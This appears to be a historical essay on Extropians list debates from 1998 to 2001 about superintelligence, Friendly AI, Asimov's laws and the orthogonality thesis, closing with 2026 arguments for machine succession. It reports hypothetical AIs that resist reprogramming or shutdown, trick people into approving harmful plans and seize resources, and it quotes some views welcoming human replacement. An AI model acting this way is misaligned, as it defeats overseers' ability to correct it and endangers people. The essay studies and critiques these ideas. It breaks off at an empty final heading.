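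Yudkowsky said he worked out what would happen without him and then pushed for the first good event in that sequence. "When I try a Yudkowskyless projection," he wrote, "I get nanowar before AI before uploading." If uploading had come before AI, he would have supported uploading and treated AI as a toy.

Yudkowsky also argued that the peace since 1945 wouldn't last. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to wreck the planet, they had built them slowly and in plain view, and either could strike back. With assemblers, he said, one man in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours of finishing the basic unit. There would be too many such people to deter, and the weapons could copy themselves.

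Den Otter answered that more than fifty years without a nuclear war was a good precedent, and that most people would probably survive one anyway. He thought people could hide from self-copying machines, fight them, or escape into space, and later suggested a bunker in Australia. But he thought a hostile superintelligence would find everyone. Yudkowsky saw little difference between "vaporizing the Earth and just toasting it to charcoal", and added that an AI, unlike a nanomachine, might have a conscience.

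Den Otter thought a delay would be worth having even if it only postponed the end, because a decade of life is better than nothing. Yudkowsky multiplied 50,000 years of human history by an average population of 100 million and got five trillion years of human experience. Ten more years for six billion people would add about 1%, which he called a "minor fluctuation". This is a strange way to value a life, since by the same arithmetic the murder of a whole city would hardly matter. Den Otter replied that a decade matters to the person who gets it, and that earlier generations were irrelevant.

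Yudkowsky also made a more practical point about delay. Den Otter had joked that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI "wouldn't be all that hard", and Yudkowsky compared this to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Besides working on AI, he was studying how to enhance brains and what would motivate an AI, so shooting him would stop all three projects. People who try to slow one technology can easily slow the research that would make it safer. This doesn't apply to every kind of delay, since governments can restrict the building of powerful AIs while funding research on their motives.

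The deadline was wrong, as nobody had built an assembler by 2015 or has built one since. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) took the deadline seriously enough to propose developing AI as open source, with a target date of 2010. If programmers had met that date, they would have given up years of possible safety research to escape a danger that never came. He couldn't have known this in 1999, but he was more confident than his evidence justified. Anyone who is sure that another disaster is close can use the same argument to justify almost any haste.

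### Bradbury and the order of inventions

On 5 August, den Otter persuaded Yudkowsky that uploading might come in 2019 instead of 2040. That was a year before Yudkowsky's date for AI, so by his own rule he should have supported uploading, unless nanotechnology would speed up AI as well.

Robert Bradbury had argued the day before that the hard step was building a general molecular assembler. Once people had one, they could turn the material of the solar system into computers, and within weeks or months they would have about 10^25 times the processing power of a brain. A superintelligence would appear almost at once and could work out how to upload people soon afterwards. But chemists might first learn to make computer circuits that assembled themselves from molecules. People would then have enough computing power to run uploads but no means of converting planets.

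| Which comes first | What Bradbury expected |
|---|---|
| Diamond-based assemblers | Superintelligence before uploading |
| Self-assembling molecular computers | Uploading before superintelligence |

On this view, neither man's preference mattered much, because the outcome depended on which group of chemists and engineers finished first. Bradbury added that the order might differ between civilizations, which could give their superintelligences different personalities. He tried to explain what would cause uploads to come first, whereas Hanson's 1994 essay had explored what would follow if they did.

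Bradbury's two cases are less reliable than they look because they depend on hardware alone. Uploading also needs a scanner and a good model of every kind of brain cell, and molecular computers would supply neither. A computer that can run an upload can also run an AI of about the same size, so the hardware in his second case would have helped Yudkowsky's programmers too. Engineers have since built very capable AI on ordinary silicon chips, without either of Bradbury's inventions, while nobody has come close to uploading a person. Yudkowsky was right about the order of the two technologies, although for most of the thread he gave the wrong reason for the urgency.

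Den Otter disagreed that the order was beyond people's control. He told Yudkowsky that AI researchers "directly and disproportionately influence the odds", and that if some of the leading ones switched to enhancement, it might come first. He wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, rather than predict the order and adjust to it. But he overestimated what a few volunteers could do, since uploading needed decades of work in microscopy and neuroscience, and even the AI researchers on the list were a tiny part of their field.

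### "There is no life raft"

Den Otter accused Yudkowsky of punching holes in a sinking ship when he should have been building a life raft. Yudkowsky liked the first half of the metaphor. "There is no life raft," he wrote. "Humanity *will* sink." He argued that everything must grow or die, so people should punch the holes "and hope we can breathe water". When Den Otter advised him to "grow some gills before you sink the ship", Yudkowsky refused, writing, "I'm not a gill-grower! I'm a ship-sinker!"

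The joke conflates two endings. People might gradually change until nobody would call them human, which most Extropians wanted, or a machine might kill everyone. The claim that everything must grow or die is a reason to accept the first ending but not the second.

Yudkowsky was prepared to accept either. He had told Hughes that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and he now wrote that it was "not my job to care whether or not humanity survives". He said he had once believed that the Singularity was absolutely good and that the machines would be nice, but had since decided that he had no idea what absolute good was. He thought a superintelligence had the best chance of finding it, if it existed, and he had stopped caring about anything else, including his own life.

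Yudkowsky didn't want people to die, and he distinguished his position from that of Moravec, whom he called "only half a fanatic". Moravec thought it was right for machines to replace people. Yudkowsky considered this a guess about a question that only superintelligences could answer. He would have opposed any attempt by Moravec to program human extinction into the first AIs, just as he would have opposed programming them with Asimov's laws.

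The comparison of 1% against 10% was meant for people who cared about surviving. Yudkowsky considered whether his own goal put him in conflict with them and concluded that it didn't, because even at his most pessimistic he thought AI was humanity's best chance. Den Otter was unimpressed. He thought Yudkowsky served "Truth" as other people serve God, and pointed out that someone who had changed his mind so completely once might do it again.

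### Whether design could change the odds

In his message of 28 July, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought den Otter was attached to a mere 1% chance because it looked like something den Otter could increase, "while the probability of a friendly SI is absolute". A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky wrote, "I know how to program altruism into an AI". If programmers can give an AI altruism, they can raise the chance that it will be benevolent by doing that better.

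The two statements are consistent only in Yudkowsky's special sense of altruism. For him, programming altruism meant building a mind that looked for the right thing to do, without a bias towards itself. Whether the right thing included keeping people alive would be a fact about morality that no programmer could change, and the 50% was his estimate of the chance that it did.

This requires every superintelligence to reach the same moral conclusions, whatever its designers put into it. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect that they would. In March he had written that sufficiently intelligent minds would arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". The second reason came in a reply to Jeff Davis, who had proposed testing an AI on limited hardware and adjusting its code until it behaved. On 7 August Yudkowsky told him that nobody could design a self-modifying system and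 keep it under control. He thought an AI with strange motives might become somewhat more intelligent than people, but never superintelligent.

Yudkowsky called this "a design fact", but no one had ever built such a system, so he had no way of knowing. His first reason works for questions whose answers don't depend on what anyone wants. Two good mathematicians will agree on whether a number is prime, but one may like chess and the other gardening, and more intelligence won't change that. Den Otter held that goals are always like these preferences. In March, Yudkowsky himself had allowed that superintelligences might be "sensitive to the initial conditions".

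Den Otter also wrote on 5 August that the original program would certainly contain bugs, which the AI might amplify in disastrous ways as it rewrote itself. He also warned that an outsider might slip in a virus, or that the military might get the AI first and put it in a cruise missile. Yudkowsky later replied that an intelligent AI would teach itself to correct its programmers' errors. It would have good reason to correct an error that made it slower or less accurate. But a machine with the wrong goal would judge any correction to that goal by the goal itself, and would see the correction as damage.

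On 14 September Yudkowsky made an argument that doesn't depend on fixed odds. He wrote that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while becoming a superintelligence, programmers could use the same pattern to build one that was reliably benevolent. So if motives can survive the change, programmers can give a machine better ones than den Otter's, and if they can't, den Otter gains nothing by going first. This is probably the best argument against uploading that either man produced, although it assumes that programmers could understand and copy whatever kept the motives stable.

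It is a much worse argument for hurrying. If design can improve the odds, then spending more time on it has a benefit, which Yudkowsky had left out when he counted the harm of delay. Suppose that five more years of research would raise the chance of a benevolent AI from 10% to 40%. Someone who cared only about survival should wait, unless the risk of dying in those five years was above 75%. Even an improvement from 50% to 60% would justify a risk of up to one in six.

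By early 2001 Yudkowsky had changed how he calculated humanity's chance of survival. He now wrote that it was the product of three probabilities: that AI would come before nanotechnology, that a friendly AI was possible, and that the first group to build an AI would succeed in making it friendly. The last depends on the programmers. In 2008, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he admitted that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality" in those years.

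## How control became the main question, 1998 to 2001

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was right, so he saw no need to control one. By 2001 he was designing machines that would have benevolent goals from the start. Members of the Extropians list had already discussed many of the arguments against his old view, in two threads that did not begin as discussions of how to prevent a disaster. One, in 1998, turned to Asimov's laws of robotics, and the other, in 1999, was about whether intelligent machines would expect wages.

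### Asimov's laws and the loophole

The 1998 thread began with emotions. On 22 June, den Otter (1998) argued in *The AI revolution* that AIs wouldn't need them, because emotions exist to help people survive. Anders Sandberg thought this was a fallacy, since people also use emotions to decide what matters. The next day den Otter proposed giving an AI a single "urge", to solve puzzles. On 24 June he said he wanted a machine that does research at great speed and "dutifully serves and protects humans" without thinking about ethics. A year later he was calling it suicidal to build an AI and hope it would be kind.

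Sandberg answered that "serve and protect humans" is already an ethical rule, and that a machine can't apply it well without thinking about it. If the owner asked for a weapon that would kill everyone who disagreed with him, the machine should work out that refusing is the best way to protect people, including the owner, whose enemies would soon attack him with something equally nasty. Many cases would be harder, so the machine would have to extend its ethics to situations its programmers had never considered, or it would be "inefficient or dangerous".

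Sandberg mentioned in passing that some of Asimov's robots had come up with a "zeroth law", whose logic he didn't follow. On 2 July Hara Ra, another member, explained it, starting with the original three laws from memory:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

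Hara Ra then imagined a robot that could save 100 people only by killing one. It would break the first law whatever it did, and would probably freeze, which was the worst choice. Hara Ra's zeroth law, which overrides the other three, requires a robot that can't avoid harm to choose the least harm. Asimov's own version forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole, but in effect it also permits a robot to kill.

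Within an hour Sandberg pointed out that if robots can derive a new law from the old ones and rank it above them, the designers' wording no longer limits what the robots do. A robot that began with a ban on killing could end up killing people while believing it was following the purpose of the ban.

Hara Ra suspected that a situation justifying such a step would be about as hard to construct as one of Gödel's true but unprovable statements. But Hara Ra had constructed one two days earlier, in the example of the 100 people. In a second message, Hara Ra added that the robots had taken 10,000 years to invent the law, though that offers little reassurance if the machine thinks a million times faster than a person.

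Brent Allsop suggested a simpler rule, that robots should follow the same law as people and do the best possible. He thought any robot could calculate that 100 lives were worth more than one. Sandberg asked, "But what is best?" Somebody would have to give the robot values before it could calculate anything. Sandberg also imagined the lawsuits after a robot killed someone for reasons nobody could trace. He thought people would feel safer with a robot that couldn't harm them than with one that might do so through "some obscure twist of logic".

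A week earlier Sandberg had argued that a machine was dangerous if it couldn't extend its rules, and now he argued that people would fear one that could. He was right both times, because fixed rules fail in situations the people who wrote them didn't foresee, and a machine that may reinterpret its rules isn't reliably restrained by them. In July 1999 Yudkowsky called Asimov's laws "a really, really bad idea" and directed readers to his own design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, though at the time he was proposing to do without fixed values altogether.

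### "Geniebusters" and the mite-sized Exxon

Lyle Burkhead used his website, Geniebusters, to attack the prediction in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that AI systems with assemblers would make whatever people asked for, without human labour. Burkhead called such a system a Genie, meaning something that works for free and is at least as intelligent as a person. The site came up on the list in March 1999, when Sandberg complained that talk of superintelligence lacked what Burkhead called "calibration", or checking predictions against reality.

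On 13 April Burkhead posted his main argument. He imagined ordering the head of the oil company Exxon to build a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields within five years. In the story, the executive agrees and the whole company drops everything else to build it. Nobody would believe this. Burkhead then imagined a company with the same abilities whose employees were the size of mites, and asked why it would be any more willing to take his orders.

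Burkhead concluded that robots are either automatons or agents. Someone has to program automatons in detail, so their work isn't free. Agents make their own decisions, so someone has to pay them or motivate them in another way. In an earlier message (Burkhead, 1999), he had granted that many human employees were "for all practical purposes, automatons" and that machines could replace them. He thought the boundary between the two groups would always exist and called this a logical point that no technology could change.

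Most of the replies concerned wages:

- Brown (1999), in *Geniebusters*, noted that programmers had often written programs without minds to do things that people had thought required one, and expected this to continue.
- Mike Lorrey wrote that people want pay because of how their motives evolved, and that an AI has no children to house. If it did ask for something, the price would be its electricity and a share of the hardware.
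- Peter McCluskey argued, much as Hanson had about uploads, that cheap copying would bring the price down to roughly the cost of the hardware. He distrusted intuitions about prices, because ten years earlier he wouldn't have believed that search engines would be free.

Yudkowsky told Burkhead that human selfishness was "quite independent of our intelligence" and even interfered with it. When Greg Burch raised the same objection that December, Yudkowsky again attributed selfishness to evolution and asked, "Why shouldn't an AI work for free?" He added that even an AI with its own motives might happily trade a million hours of its time for one hour of a person's.

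The critics were right that a capable machine need not want pay. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without wanting anything in return. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) was still arguing that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved, and a reader forwarded the essay to the successors of the Extropians list.

But Burkhead's question was better than the one his critics answered. Exxon's employees ignore his orders because they want other things. A mite-sized Exxon would obey only if its builders had succeeded in making it want to obey, or to build pipelines. If motives are independent of intelligence, a builder can leave out greed but can't count on kindness appearing by itself. Yudkowsky applied this principle to selfishness in April 1999, but in July he was still writing that altruism was the default.

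Burkhead wasn't worried about disobedient machines, but on 15 April he predicted that the next 50 years would bring an extinction, probably the greatest in 200 million years, that few humans would survive. He blamed Darwinian competition and said that people who saw reality clearly would survive.

### The Indiana symposium and Bill Joy

By this time the subject was reaching people who had never heard of the list. Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT had all published books about intelligent machines within a few months. On 6 March 1999, more than 300 people attended an Indiana University symposium called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* Max More forwarded a copy of the article, *When humans are obsolete* (Miller, 1999), to the Extropians.

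Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, thought the books ignored economics. He asked whether superintelligent machines would grow, spring up or come from companies. Manufacturers wanted robotic arms, and he saw little demand for machines that could do everything. He also thought people had more to fear from their dependence on "dumb" systems, such as the programs that might fail at the start of 2000. Kling was wrong about demand, since companies have found an enormous market for general-purpose AI. But he was right to ask who would build the machines, because the builders' interests would influence what the machines were for.

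Benjamin Kuipers, who headed the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, called AI one of the half-dozen greatest scientific challenges. He said people could understand intelligence without building a superior version of it, just as they can know how to split atoms without building a nuclear arsenal that could destroy life.

A year later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reached a much larger audience as the cover story of *Wired*'s April issue. Bill Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In autumn 1998 he had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. One passage troubled him, and on the next page he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

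Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought he had to answer the argument. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else's work.

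People on the Extropians list usually imagined losing control to a machine that outwitted its owners. In Kaczynski's first case, people give up control through a series of small, sensible steps, so making every machine obedient wouldn't prevent the loss.

Joy also quoted a passage from Moravec's new book, *Robot*. It described how, after a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. When Joy asked Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, about this over dinner, Hillis answered that the changes would be gradual and people would get used to them.

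Joy's own argument was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were especially dangerous because an engineered germ or a self-copying machine could multiply, unlike a bomb. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought that a small group, or even one person, would soon be able to cause comparable destruction with these newer technologies. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

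Joy's argument fits engineered diseases, which are dangerous because they spread, better than it fits AI. Even a single superintelligent machine would be dangerous, because it could plan. Joy wanted to restrict what people could know and build, and he offered little advice about what goals a machine should have if somebody built one anyway.

### How the Extropians and their allies answered Joy

Joy debated Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle and others at Stanford in April 2000, and a member of the Extropians mailing list described the debate to the list. Joy talked mostly about people making deadly germs in their basements, and put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. The member suspected Joy of seeking fame and disliked his remedy, which seemed authoritarian, but thought many of his concerns were valid. Nobody on the panel or the list seemed to deny that extinction was possible, and they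 disagreed with Joy mainly about what to do.

Merkle's answer was a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines would carry few instructions of their own and take the rest from a central transmitter, so that they couldn't get out of control. The member noticed that these machines would also accept bad instructions if their security failed.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, collected replies to Joy on its news page. It agreed that his point about giving individuals so much power was important, but said it was "not a new point". It also publicised the objections of Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT. Dertouzos argued that people can't agree even in hindsight on whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to give up. He wanted to wait for evidence that was more than imagined.

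If people can't foresee consequences, though, they can't be confident that going ahead is safe either. Waiting for evidence works when the first accident is small enough to learn from, but the first accident with an engineered plague or a hostile superintelligence might not be.

### Hall's "Ethics for Machines"

J. Storrs Hall, who had moderated sci.nanotech, argued in his 2000 essay "Ethics for Machines" that people should build consciences into intelligent machines, rather than ban them or hope for the best. Hall thought humans have an instinct for learning a moral code, much as they have one for learning a language, and that codes last when they help the groups that follow them to flourish. He hoped that machines would become morally better than people.

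Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, sent the Foresight Institute a critique of Hall. He complained that Hall used shifting definitions, confused describing morality with prescribing it, and never justified the implied goal of "group dynamism". Voss also thought that Hall was wrong to condemn self-interest and to deny that morality could be derived by reason, and that Hall overlooked how much morality depends on high intelligence and consciousness. Voss offered his own essay, "Ethics for Transhumans", as an alternative.

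The complaint about the goal is serious. If a code is good because it helps a group flourish, who belongs to the group matters a great deal, since a society of machines might flourish better without people. But Voss's faith in reason wouldn't have made machines safe either, unless a very intelligent machine that works out what is moral also acts on it. Hall at least recognised that somebody would have to give the machine a conscience.

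### From any superintelligence to a friendly one

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages, which he later described in a series of essays. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he wrote that his plan from 1996 to 2000 had been to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", by whatever method looked like it might work. Some of the dates below come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

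| Date | Document or event | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | First version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* | Programmers can build an AI that looks for the right goals itself |
| March 1999 | Post to the Extropians list | Humanity has at most a 30% chance of surviving and needs superhuman intelligence "*real soon*" |
| 1 January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity*, version 1.0 | Programmers should develop AI as open source |
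| 2000 | Singularity Institute founded | The institute will hasten AI |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Programmers should give an AI benevolent goals, as a precaution |
| About 2002 | Idea of an "optimization process" | The 1990s design would have killed everyone |
| December 2004 | Post to his own mailing list, SL4 | Safe AI is harder than AI, and has to come first |

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list. According to the institute's own history, published under its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than people. That history places the realisation that such a machine's values were a problem in 2000–2003. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden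 2023) instead describes the institute as aiming for *safe* advanced AI from the beginning, and finds it unclear when it stopped trying to speed AI up. MIRI's version is less flattering to the institute, so MIRI has less reason to invent it, and it matches what Yudkowsky was writing in 1999.

At first, Yudkowsky didn't think he had been wrong. He called Friendly AI a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", in which case a superintelligence would find no true morality and would need goals from its programmers. He later thought that having this backup made it easier to doubt his main plan, because he could admit a 10% chance of error, then 20%, without giving up hope for the world. The backup also let him keep most of his strategy. He dropped the open-source project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He answered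 calls for government control with the usual arguments against relinquishment. In 2008 he still thought those arguments were mostly correct about governments, but he no longer expected scientists or private companies to do much better.

### How a friendly machine would take correction

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed a solution to the problem Sandberg had found in Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would help its programmers find gaps in the rules, and he didn't want them to treat it as a prisoner who would escape through any gap. Burden summarises the design as an AI whose main goal is to become friendlier, and which revises its idea of friendliness as it gathers evidence.

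In an invented example, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it considers drugging everyone or improving their lives. The programmers are horrified by the drug plan and explain that they meant well-being. An AI with a fixed goal has no reason to care what they meant, but one that treats its goal as a guess about their meaning takes the explanation as evidence and might now think it 80% likely that well-being is the real goal.

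| Plan | Score for smiles | Score for well-being | Value to an AI fixed on smiles | Value to an AI that is 80% sure of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Improve people's lives | 60 | 90 | 60 | 84 |

The last column is the sum of each score times its probability, so improving lives gets 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84. The uncertain AI changes its plan, while the other AI would resist anyone who tried to reprogram it, because a new goal would mean fewer smiles.

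This was a real advance on a list of laws, but the programmers still have to specify correctly whose words count as evidence, and about what. If the AI learns from what people tell it, it might frighten or trick them into saying that the drugs are fine. It will also stop listening once it becomes certain, even if it is wrong.

Later researchers found a similar difficulty with off switches. Burden describes a proof by Nate Soares and colleagues that any value an AI could put on being switched off has side effects. If the value is too low, the AI resists being switched off, and if it is too high, the AI provokes people into pressing the button. If the values are balanced, the AI takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

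The smiles in the example resemble a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to build superintelligent machines that would recognise expressions of human happiness and value them. Five years later Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He told Hibbard that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published the one he quoted. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. He pointed out that the framework separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, just as Yudkowsky did. By then neither man expected intelligence alone to produce good motives, but they disagreed about which motives to put in and how.

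### What earlier writers had already worked out

Most of the worries in these debates were decades old. Roger Clarke's two-part analysis, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), appeared in *IEEE Computer* more than four years before the list discussed the laws. The other earlier statements in the table come from Muehlhauser's timeline.

| Idea | Earlier statement | What the debates of 1998 to 2001 added |
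|---|---|---|
| A rule to protect people can ruin their lives | In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines that must "guard men from harm" control everything people do and lobotomize those who resist | Sandberg's point that a robot can derive new rules that override the original ones |
| A machine's motives matter more than its off switch | Good, 1959 and 1970 | A design for goals that programmers could correct |
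| People could build a superintelligence first and ask it to solve ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky's attempt to carry this out, and his discovery of what was wrong with it |

Good had said only that the last idea was an approach that "cannot be ruled out", because philosophers had made so little progress in 2,500 years. Yudkowsky apparently reached the idea independently and made it his life's work, so he had to consider what such a machine would do while it looked for the answer.

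The Singularity Institute was also new. Thirty years after Good asked for such an association, it could pay someone to work on control full time, although its founders had created it for a different purpose. Judging by these threads, control became the main question for a small group rather than for the Extropians as a whole, most of whom had no plans to build an AI.

### Why intelligence doesn't supply good goals

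In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the end of his old belief to around 2002, though a reader who remembered the period put most of the change about a year earlier. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without a mind. He saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

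The idea let him stop thinking of a superintelligence as a very wise person. He pictured it instead as a machine with two main parts. One is a model that predicts what each possible action would lead to. The other is a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The machine works through these steps:

1. For each action, it estimates the probability of every outcome.
2. It multiplies each probability by that outcome's score and adds up the results.
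3. It takes the action with the highest total.

Better predictions make the machine more capable, but they don't change the scores it gives to outcomes. Somebody could reverse every score, making the best outcome the worst, without changing the model that makes the predictions. The new machine would be exactly as intelligent as the old one and would work just as hard for the opposite result, so at least one of the two must be acting wrongly.

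Yudkowsky then reconsidered his 1990s design. That AI would have started without a final goal and collected whatever might be useful once it found one. Because computers and energy are useful for nearly any goal, it would have turned everything within reach, including people, into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". If no true goal existed, it would never have stopped. Den Otter had warned him in 1999 that a superintelligence would seek resources whatever its other aims, and Yudkowsky now saw that his own design would have sought only resources.

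Bostrom later named the general principle the orthogonality thesis. Burden describes it as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, where intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into a factory for them.

Taken literally, the thesis has exceptions. For example, a machine that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The summary Yudkowsky wrote for Caplan in 2016 is more careful and covers only "compact" goals. In it he also rejects moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly recognises something as right must have some motive to do it. His old plan had depended on something like that view. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice" but found the other claims too full of jargon to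 judge. He didn't need to judge them, because the case for working on safety requires only that a very intelligent machine could have harmful goals.

A commenter on the 2008 essay, Roko, raised a different objection, that not every mind is a utility maximizer, and gave the example of a program that switches forever between two states. Another commenter answered that the program maximizes a function that gives a high score to switching. Roko replied that anything maximizes something in this sense, so the description explains nothing. This is a fair criticism of treating every mind as an optimizer. But the hope that intelligence brings benevolence still fails if even one kind of highly intelligent machine can have bad goals and somebody might build it.

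The thesis also doesn't show that harmful goals are *likely*, which depends on how people build the machine. In his December 2004 post to SL4, Yudkowsky blamed part of his mistake on taking a view he had defended about people and applying it to machines. Relatives and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He had argued that in humans it does have something to do with kindness and maturity, and he still thought so.

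The new view reversed Yudkowsky's reasoning about speed. When he thought any superintelligence would do, the fastest project seemed best. By 2004 he thought a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, so a fast project would probably build the wrong kind. He now wanted to use only methods he understood completely, and admitted that he missed being able to throw "cool-seeming algorithms" at the problem. He had also become impatient with people who only made forecasts. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil met any suggestion of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension".

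The 2004 post was a reply to Justin Corwin, an AI developer who wanted to tell investors what AI was "likely to actually do for us". Yudkowsky wrote that AI was likely to "Turn the solar system into paperclips", and that getting it to do something *for us* "takes a little more work".

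## Which framings are still held in 2026

After Yudkowsky changed his mind, people continued to disagree about what should happen when machines overtake humans. In 2026 some well-known AI researchers still welcome machines as humanity's heirs, and companies are connecting brains to computers. Yudkowsky now wants people to become more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Sutton's case for succession

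Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped to found the field of reinforcement learning and is probably the most eminent researcher who defends succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
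3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four claims, but people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree on something narrow. For example, governments with little else in common agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. The claim about power is Moravec's argument from competition without the arithmetic. It describes the relationship between humans and other animals well, but the cleverest humans seldom run anything. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than Moravec's, and Max More could have accepted it in 1996, because Sutton counts a transfer of power to AI-augmented people as succession.

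Sutton also thinks people should be glad. Humans, animals and plants are "replicators", which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Machines that people design, and that then design other machines, would begin an "age of design", which Sutton considers one of the four great stages of the universe. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

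Today's AI doesn't fit this picture well, because engineers design the training process but nobody fully understands the networks it produces. In that respect, which matters most to Sutton, these systems are more like children than buildings.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is bad enough to make him open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring. He suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm,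 but not planning their careers.

Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because people who object cannot decline if power will pass to machines whatever anyone does. Moravec's position had the same problem in 1995, when he told Platt that objectors would get used to it.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also holds that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Contributors to AIList argued about this in 1983. But even if he is right, a duty not to enslave such systems wouldn't oblige people to create them and then give them control of the world.

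Some people defend succession more bluntly. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. Musk didn't write that people should disappear, but the comparison suggests they would have little left to do once superintelligence is running.

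Michael Druggan, another supporter, would like humans and superintelligence to coexist. But in an exchange reproduced in the newsletter *AI 161 Part 2*, he says superintelligence is so valuable that it is "a risk worth taking", and calls someone "selfish" for preferring that their child live. In 1999 Yudkowsky was also willing to risk everyone's life, but he expected the machine to discover what was right. Druggan values the machine itself, which makes his view open to Penrose's old worry that the machine might feel nothing at all.

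### Moravec after thirty years

Moravec stopped giving talks and interviews a few years after publishing *Robot*, but in April 2026, aged 77, he let the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans visit him at home in Pennsylvania. He still expects machines to replace people and still doesn't mind, but he no longer thinks anyone will control how it happens. "We're going to have to make way for them anyway," he said, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026).

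In the 1990s Moravec assumed that programmers would write a robot's motives directly into its software. In a 1995 remark archived by Elon University, he said that crafting the machines and the laws that controlled them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". Those laws were supposed to give people on Earth a long and comfortable retirement. But engineers can't write motives into neural networks this way, and Moravec has noticed that these networks already "weasel out of restrictions".

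Moravec had a good chance to foresee the success of neural networks. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him, Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec thought Hinton was copying a structure nobody understood, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land.

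Huxiu also describes a debate in Germany where Joseph Weizenbaum argued that Moravec was in effect talking about the genocide of biological humans. This explains Weizenbaum's comparison with *Mein Kampf* better than anything Platt reported. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. That is true, but every person dies eventually too, and people don't accept that as an excuse for killing someone.

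### The November 2026 dispute over handing over decisions

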